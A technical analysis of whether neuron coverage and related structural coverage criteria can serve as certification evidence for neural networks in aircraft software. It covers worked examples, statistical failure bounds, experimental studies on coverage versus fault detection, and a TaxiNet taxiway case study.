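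## Analysis: can neuron coverage do the work of structural coverage?

DO-178C includes structural coverage because it measures how thoroughly requirements-based tests exercise the code and helps reveal unintended functions. Neuron coverage could replace it only if it did the same for the learned weights. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argues that structural coverage does not work for networks because full coverage is too easy to reach and because it cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

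### What a single test can cover

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% neuron coverage. Whether this is true depends on what the tester counts as coverage.

A program normally runs a network with a loop that repeats the same few lines for every neuron. In the example network, the three neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The input (1, 0) gives sums of 1, −1 and 0. If the code checks whether each sum is above zero, this one test runs every line and produces both outcomes of that check. It therefore completes statement coverage, decision coverage and even MC/DC, so the objection is correct for ordinary code coverage.

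That score also depends on programming style. A programmer could write a separate "if" for each neuron instead of a loop, and the program would compute the same answers. Decision coverage would then require six outcomes. The test (1, 0) produces three of them, and a second test, (0.5, 1), produces the rest.

The objection is usually too strong when applied to neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered only if its output exceeds a threshold. No input can activate both h₁ and h₂, so the example network needs two tests, such as (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). One exception is a network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are always above zero, so any single test scores 100% if the threshold is zero. A weaker form of the objection still holds for other networks. Sekhon cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to full neuron coverage, and 25 tests are far too few to show that an aircraft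 function has been tested thoroughly. Goodloe likewise considers it easy to activate every neuron, "but not very meaningful either".

Ordinary code coverage is still worth measuring. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft joint standard leaves DO-178C unchanged for the software that runs the network. If the tests never run a line that caps any sum too large for the aircraft computer to store, an engineer can ask which requirement calls for the cap, then add a test or remove the line. But code coverage cannot check the network's weights.

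The joint standard's first edition will go no higher than level C, where DO-178C requires only statement coverage, so a single test might formally meet the guidance. An authority would learn almost nothing from that test about the network's learned behaviour.

### A gap that nobody can trace

When tests miss a line of conventional code, the engineer traces the line to a requirement and decides what to do. Cofer points out that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to specific requirements. A coverage gap in a neural network therefore loses most of its diagnostic value.

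Suppose a set of tests never switches on neuron 57. DO-178C offers four explanations for untested code, and none carries over well:

- **A missing test.** No requirement mentions neuron 57, so the engineer doesn't know which requirement needs another test.
- **A missing requirement.** The engineer would first have to work out what the neuron does.
- **Dead code.** Sun and colleagues suggest that a neuron whose output is zero for every training example is redundant. But deleting it is safe only if it stays off throughout the ODD, which training examples cannot prove.
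- **Deactivated code.** Nobody decided to switch the neuron off.

The engineer could search for an input that activates the neuron, but that test would be derived from the network's structure, and DO-178C requires tests to be derived from requirements.

Better displays help to some extent. DNNCov, presented in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), lets developers compare and visualise several criteria for the same network and tests, which its creators believe will help with debugging. A display can show where a gap is, but the engineer still has to work out what would close it. Sun and colleagues' criteria allow engineers to score groups of neurons. If engineers could establish that one group responds to runway markings, a gap there would suggest a lack of images with visible markings. They would have to establish what each group responds to before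 they could use its score as evidence.

### Full coverage of a network that is wrong

Suppose a network must output the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, but training produces one that outputs h₁ + h₂ + h₃. It passes all six of these tests:

| Test (x₁, x₂) | Neurons on (sum of zero or more) | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | h₁, h₃ | 1 | 1 |
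| (0, 0.5) | h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | h₂, h₃ | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | h₁, h₂ | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 1 | 1 |

The tests achieve full neuron coverage. They also produce all six possible on/off patterns in the network, which is full safety coverage, the strictest of the criteria. Yet the network is wrong whenever both inputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. For (0.5, 0.5), for example, it outputs 0 instead of 0.5. Dividing each neuron's range into more sections doesn't help, because tests of the form (v, 0), (0, v) and (1, v) can reach every section, however many there are, and the network gets all of these tests right.

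These tests were chosen to miss the fault by giving each one an input of exactly 0 or 1. A few random tests would expose it. So would input coverage with four intervals per input, because it requires tests in the middle of the range.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for neuron coverage with a network that might mistake a face with a red nose for a car. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. But a picture of an ordinary face activates the first and a picture of a red car activates the second, so the tests can cover both neurons without including a face with a red nose.

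The abstract of a talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, explains why unintended behaviour is harder to locate in a network. In conventional software, it belongs to an identifiable part of the structure, such as particular lines of code, whereas in machine learning it may emerge from the training data. In the example above, the same three neurons produce both right and wrong answers, so no neuron is used only by the faulty behaviour.

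Missing data are harder still to detect. If a runway network's training images contain no fog, its developers can cover every neuron with fog-free images and never discover the omission. Structural coverage also misses requirements that nobody implemented, but DO-178C addresses this by requiring developers to trace every requirement to code and tests. The closest equivalent for a network is to check the data against the ODD.

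### Targets that no test can reach

Under DO-178C, a team should reach full coverage or justify any gaps. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that tests rarely cover every pair of neurons. Their lowest sign-sign score, 86.7%, came from a digit-recognition network with hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, which gives 22,852 pairs between neighbouring hidden layers. If the score applies evenly to those pairs, about 3,000 remain uncovered, and an engineer would have to find out which are impossible to cover and which are only difficult.

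The faulty network shows that a coverage target can be impossible to reach. If its output neuron applies ReLU to h₁ + h₂ + h₃, the sum can never be negative, so the output neuron never changes sign and sign-sign coverage is 0 of 3 for any set of tests. This is easy to prove here but could be very difficult to prove in a large network. Conventional programs can also contain unreachable code, but a programmer can usually explain or rewrite it.

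### The case for stricter criteria

Sun and colleagues agree that neuron coverage is too weak, and they propose their MC/DC-inspired criteria as a remedy. They call criterion A weaker than criterion B if full coverage under B guarantees full coverage under A. They prove the relations below using their simplified versions of multisection and boundary coverage.

| Full coverage by | Guarantees full coverage by | Condition |
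|---|---|---|
| Multisection | Neuron coverage | No neuron's recorded range is just zero |
| Sign-sign or value-sign | Neuron coverage | The threshold is zero |
| Sign-value or value-value | Multisection and boundary | The definition of a significant change matches the section or boundary |
| Value-sign or value-value | Top-k | The definition of a significant change matches the ranking |
| Safety coverage | Sign-sign | The tester excludes pairs that no test can cover |

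The relations are guaranteed only under the stated conditions. The proof for multisection coverage uses a definition of significant change suited to each section. Sun and colleagues' experiments instead used fixed rules, such as a doubling in value, which do not provide the same guarantee. The condition in the last row is needed because the six tests above achieve full safety coverage of the faulty network but no sign-sign coverage of its output. The relations also apply only to full scores, so a sign-sign score of 90% does not guarantee any particular level of neuron coverage.

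Stricter criteria answer the objection that a few tests are enough to achieve high neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues found that a few of their tests did so, while sign-sign coverage fell short of 100% on eight of their ten digit-recognition networks. But a pair of neurons is no easier to trace to a requirement than a single neuron, and there are many more pairs that may be impossible to cover. It takes experiments to determine whether stricter criteria find more faults.

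*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which introduced the covariance-based score NLC, argues that criteria which divide neuron outputs into fixed targets cannot properly describe how varied a test set is. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects that an extra test can lower the NLC score, and that the order of the tests can affect it. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the example network's original three tests lowers the unadjusted score from about 1.33 to about 0.94, even though this is the test that exposes the faulty network. NLC is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing, because the score can fall when testers add a useful test.

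### Coverage as a guide to testing

A more modest defence is that coverage can help developers look for faults even if it cannot show when they have looked enough. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as the one in *TensorFuzz* (2018), already use it this way. Pei and colleagues argue that searching only for disagreements between networks may keep turning up the same underlying fault, and that adding a coverage target pushes the search towards different ones.

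This defence avoids several of the objections. When a requirement sets the error limit, a failure counts whether or not anyone can explain the neurons involved. Unreachable targets waste search time, but nobody has to justify them to an authority.

Coverage may also help show where data is thin. Sun and colleagues expect their measures to help experts judge whether a data set is adequate. If only 12 of 50,000 training images activate a particular neuron, an engineer can look at those 12. If they all show snow-covered runways, the developers probably need more images of snow. This partly answers the complaint that developers can't tell from an uncovered neuron what to fix. It doesn't help with conditions absent from the data, because nothing in training would lead the network to develop a neuron for them.

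Engineers should be cautious about treating every empty target as a gap in the data. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a preliminary study of the small divisions that such criteria create. Adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer, were spread throughout these divisions, but natural examples were very sparse. Many empty divisions may therefore correspond to no image an aircraft camera would record.

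Neuron coverage can help guide the search for unintended behaviour, the third of the seven evidence needs, but it doesn't provide the second, a justified stopping point.

### What failure-free tests can prove

Statistics offers a different stopping point, based on how often the network fails. Suppose a fixed network passes n independent tests drawn from real use without a single failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

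p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Failure-free tests | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developers then retrain the network, they have a new network and must start counting again.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives a failure rate of one in a billion per hour as the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control. If each test represented an hour of flight, 3 billion tests would represent about 340,000 years. A computer running 100 tests a second would finish them in less than a year. The main difficulty is obtaining 3 billion independent examples of real operation. A three-minute approach filmed at ten frames a second provides 1,800 images, but they are so similar that together they may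 provide little more evidence than one test.

The limit applies to the whole function, so the network does not have to meet it alone. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes guarding against unintended behaviour while the system is running. In one design Cofer presents, the aircraft can switch from a neural network to a backup planner. If the network failed once in 1,000 uses and the safeguard missed one in a million of those failures, the combined failure rate would be one in a billion. About 3,000 failure-free tests could then support the network's part of the claim, but the safeguard would need its own evidence.

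As with Hoeffding's bound, tests chosen to raise coverage cannot be counted as n in this formula, because they are neither independent nor a random sample of real use. Counting them can make the failure rate look too high or too low. It will look too high if a fuzzer concentrates on rare conditions that the network handles badly. If the fuzzer instead makes 3,000 altered copies of 30 clear-weather images, all 3,000 may pass even though the network fails in haze. Even for clear weather, they could provide only as much evidence as 30 independent tests, which would give a bound of 10% instead of 0.1%.

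### A 2026 proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on failure probability that requires no access to the network's internals. An authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as a certain amount of glare. The developer then uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate whether the network stays below the limit.

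RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of an image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution and rescales them if they do not. It then uses the distribution to estimate how often a disturbance would push confidence in a wrong answer past a set limit. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of images from one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

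Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations for collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is useful evidence that RoMA is accurate for ordinary error rates, but it does not show that RoMA is accurate enough to check a limit of one in a billion. If the 1% means one percentage point, it is ten million times larger than that limit.

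Assuming a bell curve creates a related problem. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while 1,000 samples seldom extend much beyond three. Checking that the samples fit the curve therefore provides little evidence about the far tail, which matters most. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails if the values are not normally distributed, and that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

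Reducing the Hoeffding margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, whereas the simpler calculation requires 4.6 billion failure-free tests. Levy and Perl accept that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could lead developers to reject networks that are safe enough.

The certificate covers only part of a network's total failure rate, because gRoMA disturbs only images that the network already classifies correctly and leaves out those it gets wrong without any disturbance. The result also applies only within the agreed range of conditions. Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system for cars, sets a limit per hour, but RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, a car's camera takes 36,000 images an hour, so the limit for each image would have to be far lower than the hourly one. Levy and Perl present the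 braking system as a proof of concept and leave certification of a deployed system to future work.

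## Experiments: does higher coverage find more faults?

Tests that satisfy a stricter coverage criterion do not necessarily expose more faults. Researchers have investigated the link between coverage and fault detection since 2017. Early papers reported that coverage rose when testers added inputs that made networks fail, and cited this as support for their criteria. Later experiments showed that coverage also rises when testers add ordinary inputs, which weakens that support considerably.

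### How such an experiment works

Researchers choose some trained networks, assemble many test sets for each, and record the coverage of every set and the number of faults it exposes. They then calculate how closely the two go together, often with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If there are m test sets with no ties, and d is the difference between a set's rank by coverage and its rank by faults, then:

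ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

A value of 1 means the rankings agree exactly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they show no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

The size of the test sets can create a false link. Suppose a network fails on 2% of images, and each image has a 0.5% chance of reaching any particular coverage target, with no connection between the two. On average, test sets of different sizes would give these results:

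| Images in the set | Coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 2 |
| 200 | 63% | 4 |
| 400 | 87% | 8 |
| 800 | 98% | 16 |

Coverage and failures rise together, so ρ = 1, but only because larger sets have more of both. Comparing sets of the same size removes this effect. Five random sets of 200 images might give:

| | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D | Set E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
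| Coverage | 60% | 62% | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Failures found | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The squared rank differences sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. If coverage predicts faults only because it reflects the number of tests, a tester could count the tests instead. This holds even if, as a defender of coverage could reply, testers normally raise coverage by running more tests.

The same problem affects real networks. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave a network called ResNet-20 a multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%, so the increase from adversarial images doesn't show that coverage responds to faults.

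### What counts as a fault

The simplest fault to count is a wrong answer to an ordinary input, such as labeling a photograph of a cat as a dog. Several wrong answers may have the same cause, so some researchers group similar ones and count each group once.

Many experiments use adversarial inputs instead. An attack program can generate thousands of failures without new labelling, because the correct answer should stay the same when the image is altered.

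Mutation testing plants a defect in the network. Each altered version is called a mutant. The tool DeepCrime creates mutants by imitating developers' mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable training setting. A test set "kills" a mutant if the results distinguish it from the original network. Because two training runs can produce different weights even without a defect, a careful tester trains several copies of each version. If the original scores 95% to 96% on a test set across its copies and the mutant scores 90% to 91%, the test set kills the mutant, but a set of easier images on which both score 99% does not. Other tools change the trained weights directly, without retraining.

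An aircraft safety assessment lists failures by their effects, such as a landing system giving the wrong runway position without warning the crew. The test result closest to such a failure is a large error on an ordinary image within the operational design domain (ODD). Even so, an error on one image may have no effect if the system compares several images before acting.

Most adversarial images are a poorer match because they depend on someone calculating a precise change to the pixels. Such changes are mainly a security concern, although some imitate dirt or poor light, which an aircraft camera could encounter. A planted defect may cause a failure but is not itself one. It resembles the development errors that learning assurance is supposed to catch, such as mislabelled training data.

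### Early results in favour of coverage

Pei and colleagues defended neuron coverage by showing that it differs between test sets that have the same code coverage. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, but a handful of images was enough to run all the code. Images of the same digit also activated more neurons in common than images of different digits did. When the team added neuron coverage to DeepXplore's search, the inputs it generated differed more from their starting images.

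These results suggest that neuron coverage reflects how varied the test images are. They do not show that higher coverage finds more distinct faults, because an image can differ greatly from its original and still trigger the same mistake as many others.

*DeepHunter* (2018) reports a more practical success, using coverage-guided fuzzing to compare versions of a network. The researchers prepared three versions of each network, A, B and C, knowing that B was better than A. They started with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that all three versions classified correctly, used the fuzzing to generate tests for C, and ran those tests on A and B. The accuracy scores mostly matched the known order. An engineer could use tests like these to compare two versions of a runway network that score equally well on ordinary images.

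However, a fuzzer also alters images and searches for failures, so its success does not show that the coverage score helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* argues that the faults reported in earlier work probably came from the search for adversarial inputs, not from high coverage. Sekhon also observed that a search could keep finding faulty behaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%, when the score could no longer guide the search and was not a sound reason to stop it.

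### Holding the number of tests fixed

Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment to separate the effect of faults from that of test-set size. They used nine pairings of a network with a data set: six image classifiers, two networks that steer cars and one that recognises spoken words. For each pairing and method of attack, they created 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). Each set mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. The experiments took more than six months, even with four running in parallel.

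If higher coverage means more faults found, test sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs should have higher coverage. With 1,000 inputs per set, multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) with that share in only one of 29 combinations of network and attack. In 13 combinations the correlation was negative, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. Strong-activation coverage did best among the five neuron-based criteria, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five combinations.

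The correlation between coverage and altered images depended heavily on the attack. On ResNet-20, strong-activation coverage correlated at 0.72 with the share of images altered by FGSM, a simple attack that takes one step in the direction that increases the network's error. The correlation was only 0.14 for an attack also designed to keep the change small. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM is more likely to produce images far from ordinary ones, which can push neurons beyond their recorded ranges. An experiment using only FGSM would therefore have made the criterion look much better than it is.

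Surprise coverage, which compares a network's responses to tests with its responses to training data, gave better results. The likelihood version had at least a moderate positive correlation on five of the nine pairings. For LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, the correlation was above 0.9 with every attack. The correlation was close to zero for ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and negative for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

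Even the good results depended on the upper limit for surprise. Chen and colleagues initially set it high enough to include every input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for LeNet-5 fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, they fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. The excluded tenth probably contained many of the adversarial images that had raised the score. An applicant would need such a limit to exclude images from outside the ODD, but Chen and colleagues found no guidance on how to set it.

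Of the nine networks, the steering networks Dave and Chauffeur are the most similar to an aircraft function because they turn camera images into a number. The table gives the correlation between coverage and the share of inputs that produced wrong outputs, again for sets of 1,000.

| Network and inputs | Neuron coverage | Multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
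| Dave, some images partly blocked | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Dave, some images with altered light | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| Dave, ordinary images only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Chauffeur, some images partly blocked | 0.28 | −0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Chauffeur, some images with altered light | −0.06 | −0.96 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Chauffeur, ordinary images only | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

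Surprise coverage was very effective for identifying test sets with many blocked or oddly lit images, which could help an engineer find unusual conditions in a large collection of recordings. But it did not help predict which sets of ordinary images would expose more errors. In Chauffeur's test sets, multisection coverage fell sharply as the share of altered images rose, so a team selecting tests for a high score would have tended to leave out the images that caused errors.

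### Mistakes on ordinary images

The rows for ordinary images are typical. Across all nine pairings and seven criteria, Chen and colleagues calculated 61 correlations for test sets without adversarial inputs. Of these, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. None reached the moderate level.

This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. LeNet-5 is 98.68% accurate, so it misclassifies about 13 of every 1,000 ordinary images, and most random sets differ by only a few mistakes. With so little variation, a correlation between mistakes and coverage is hard to detect. The larger classifier VGG-19 gets about 35% of ImageNet photographs wrong, yet none of its correlations exceeded 0.19. Even at that error rate, most random sets of 1,000 would produce between 320 and 380 mistakes. The experiment shows that coverage could not pick out the better of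 these sets, but it provides less evidence about test sets that engineers deliberately make very different.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses a more informative count, grouping similar misclassified images and treating each group as one fault. Fifty mistakes with the same apparent cause would therefore count as one fault. The study tested seven coverage criteria on six combinations of network and data set, with test sets of five sizes, which gave 210 correlations between coverage and the number of faults.

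Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion produced them consistently across the networks, data sets and sizes. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten of 210 comparisons between unrelated quantities would appear significant by chance, roughly half of them positive, so a few isolated positive correlations would be weak evidence that higher coverage finds more faults.

Geometric diversity, which compares image features and does not use activity inside the tested network, was a more reliable guide to the number of faults than the coverage criteria. An applicant with thousands of unlabelled runway images therefore has reason to choose a varied sample to label before trying to activate more neurons.

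### Raising coverage on purpose

Correlations don't show what happens when testers try to increase coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two well-known attack algorithms and added a term to each one's objective so that it also rewarded activating more neurons. They judged the resulting tests by the defects found, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread across its classes.

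For most configurations, higher neuron coverage made the tests worse on all three measures. The attacks found fewer defects, produced less natural inputs and steered the network towards a narrower set of outputs. Unnatural inputs would particularly concern an aircraft developer, because a fuzzer can activate another neuron by creating an impossible runway, which raises the coverage score without testing any condition inside the ODD.

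In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided generation with attacks that follow the gradient towards a larger error. The gradient-based attacks were better at finding faults, and retraining networks on the inputs they generated improved robustness more. The faults were again adversarial inputs, so the comparison favours methods designed to produce them.

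*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work and added a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. It also changed the retraining procedure to be closer to ordinary development. It confirmed that coverage-guided methods were less effective than gradient-based ones.

One finding from the two studies is more favourable to coverage. Retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures that coverage-guided tools had found. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the tools' wider choice of image changes, some of which a gradient-based attack cannot make. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* tested that explanation by removing those extra changes, and retraining still did not repair the failures. Coverage-guided tools may therefore find failures that gradient-based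 attacks miss. A team looking for unintended behaviour would have reason to run both, even though coverage-guided tools find fewer failures.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks, rather than test sets, to see whether those with higher coverage were harder to fool. The correlation was limited, so high coverage would be weak evidence that a network is robust.

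### The dispute over NLC

Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted many of the criticisms of older criteria when they proposed NLC, the covariance-based score, in 2023. They argued that a criterion should describe neurons' continuous outputs and the relations between them, and should work without user-chosen settings. By their account, only NLC met all eight of their design requirements. They then tested whether NLC ranked test sets in the right order and helped a fuzzer generate better tests. It outperformed the other criteria at both tasks.

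The ranking experiment used image classifiers and two groups of test sets. To test diversity, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 real images with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images and 100,000 noisy copies of the same 100. They reasoned that a good criterion should score the real images highest and the smaller set of copies lowest.

To test sensitivity to faults, Yuan and colleagues expected successful adversarial images to score above the ordinary test set, and under many older criteria they did. The researchers then altered 1,000 test images in the same way, but kept only changes that left the network's answers unchanged. They expected this set to score below the full set of 10,000 ordinary images, because it was ten times smaller and caused no new mistakes. Only NLC ranked the two sets in that order. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the unusual pixel changes, not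 to faults. This control is sensible because it separates strange inputs from inputs that make the network fail.

In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues dispute both the score and this experiment. An extra test can lower NLC, so Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that does. The score then depends on the order of the tests. For example, if four tests make a neuron output 10, −10, 5 and −5, the final score is 62.5 when 5 and −5 come first, but 100 when 10 and −10 do.

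Kim and colleagues measured the effect of test order by shuffling each test set 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap ranged from 7.46% to 10.42%. An auditor who ran the same tests in a different order could therefore get a noticeably different score.

The review identifies several other problems with NLC:

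- **No upper limit.** The score therefore cannot show when to stop testing.
- **Lost information.** Adding up the sizes of all the entries in the covariance matrix can give the same total for neurons related in quite different ways. It also counts each relation between two neurons twice.
- **One dominant layer.** The last layer contributed more than 89% of the score in every case, so the total says very little about the others.

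Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which measures the volume the outputs occupy. They concede that the determinant would take longer to compute, would still depend on test order and would still have no upper limit.

Kim and colleagues mainly object that the ranking experiment by Yuan and colleagues assumed the correct order in advance. Noisy copies of 100 images do not necessarily produce less diverse neuron activity than the full test set. Kim and colleagues compared the overall pattern of neuron activity for the full CIFAR-10 test set with the pattern for such copies. When they chose the 100 images at random, the two patterns were very similar. When they took all 100 from one cluster of similar images, the difference was nearly 200 times larger, so the choice of images mattered more than the use of copies.

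They challenged the expected order for faults by using DeepCrime to create 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test images killed 44 mutants, while images with small adversarial changes that left the original network's answers unchanged killed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it casts doubt on an experiment that treats them as worse by definition.

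Kim and colleagues accept the part of the NLC paper on guiding a fuzzer as properly designed, so NLC may still be useful for generating tests. The review contains no reply from Yuan and colleagues.

### Whether coverage should predict faults at all

Kim and colleagues also question an assumption behind most of the experiments, arguing that a weak correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs does not prove that coverage is useless. A test set of only rare, difficult cases may expose many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. In ordinary software, too, a single test that triggers a bug has lower coverage than a large test set that triggers none.

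That is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but not as evidence that a test set is good at finding faults. An applicant would then have to show that the measured breadth matters for safety. Breadth across neuron outputs has no obvious connection to the aircraft's use, unlike breadth across the conditions in an ODD.

For future experiments, Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test sets, each containing all the tests in the one before. Researchers could then see whether a criterion responds as the tests become better at killing mutants or exposing real faults. This brings back the problem of size, because every set is larger than the last. Researchers could control for size by adding the same number of random tests to a second series and comparing the two.

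They also want researchers to use a wider range of faults, ideally ones that developers have encountered. No comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet, so they recommend using mutants, which are networks with planted defects, in the meantime. For aircraft use, researchers would still need to check that a mutant causes failures that affect operations. A mutant that is slightly less accurate on clear images may matter less than one that fails only in low sun.

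### Results since 2025

In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an unresolved challenge, although coverage-guided tools generally assume that higher coverage makes errors more likely to appear. They also call for standard ways to evaluate the tools, because studies differ in their data, networks and measures of success.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The study tested several criteria, including NLC, on five models and four language tasks. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of novelty, it compared the coverage gained from adversarial inputs that caused errors with that from inputs containing harmless noise. The difference was only 0.32%. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the inputs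 being new, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and adversarial photographs.

The criteria were much better at detecting variety. They responded correctly to differences in how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and in the balance of categories in 30. Ren and colleagues also found a small benefit when coverage guided test generation. The increase in adversarial samples was 4.56% according to their abstract and 3.35% according to their introduction. Either figure is modest given the computation needed to measure activity in a large model. They recommend combining several criteria.

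These findings agree with much of the earlier work on images. Neuron-based scores often reflect how varied a test set is, so they may help in choosing tests, but they do not reliably indicate how many faults the set will expose. The findings therefore give little support for ending testing once coverage reaches a set percentage.

The evidence comes mostly from small image classifiers, so it cannot show whether higher coverage finds more faults for every aircraft function. A digit classifier chooses one of ten answers from a tiny image, whereas a runway network may have to estimate a position from a large image, and a collision avoidance network may receive five numbers and no image. The MC/DC-inspired criteria have been tested less than most, because Chen and colleagues found them too slow to include in their main experiment. Aircraft networks appear occasionally in this literature. *An Overview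 of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* includes TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway, alongside LeNet digit classifiers and ResNet-20.

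## Case studies on aircraft functions

Researchers have tried testing and verification methods on networks for several aircraft functions, including following a centreline, reading airport signs, refuelling in flight and avoiding other aircraft. All the systems below are experimental or hypothetical. A case study can show that a method works on a realistic network and where an applicant would have difficulty, but not how often the method would miss a fault, because measuring that requires many networks with known faults. A good result at one airport may also not hold at another.

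### Coverage scores for a centreline network

TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* used the DNNCov tool to measure the coverage that test images achieved on TinyTaxiNet, a 34-neuron version that takes each image as an 8 by 16 grid of brightness values. The researchers assumed no design assurance level. On 7,386 simulated test images, the network's average errors were 1.44 metres and 2.75°. The table gives the percentage coverage for TinyTaxiNet, two digit readers and ResNet20, which classifies small photographs.

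| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| Multisection, 10 sections | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| Multisection, 1,000 sections | 60.2 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 88.6 | 82.4 | 65.1 | 52.1 |
| Boundary | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
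| Strong activation | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Sign-sign | 5.8 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Sign-value | 63.5 | 8.4 | 51.6 | 28.7 |
| Value-sign | 23.1 | 13.7 | 52.2 | 41.7 |
| Value-value | 100 | 15.2 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

The researchers took TinyTaxiNet's low scores as a warning that its simulated test images might not have exercised the network enough. They also concluded from the very low boundary and strong-activation scores that the test images for all the networks closely resembled the training images. An engineer could therefore learn little from these tests about how the networks behave in unusual conditions.

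The warning about weak tests is less certain. A neuron coverage of 67.7% means that 11 of the 34 neurons never produced a positive output. If those 11 also produce none for any training image, they have no range to divide into sections. The other 23 neurons have 230 sections, and the tests reached 212, or 92%, which is close to LeNet-5's score. In that case the engineer needs a smaller network rather than more images. Running the training images through the network would show whether those 11 neurons ever produce a positive output.

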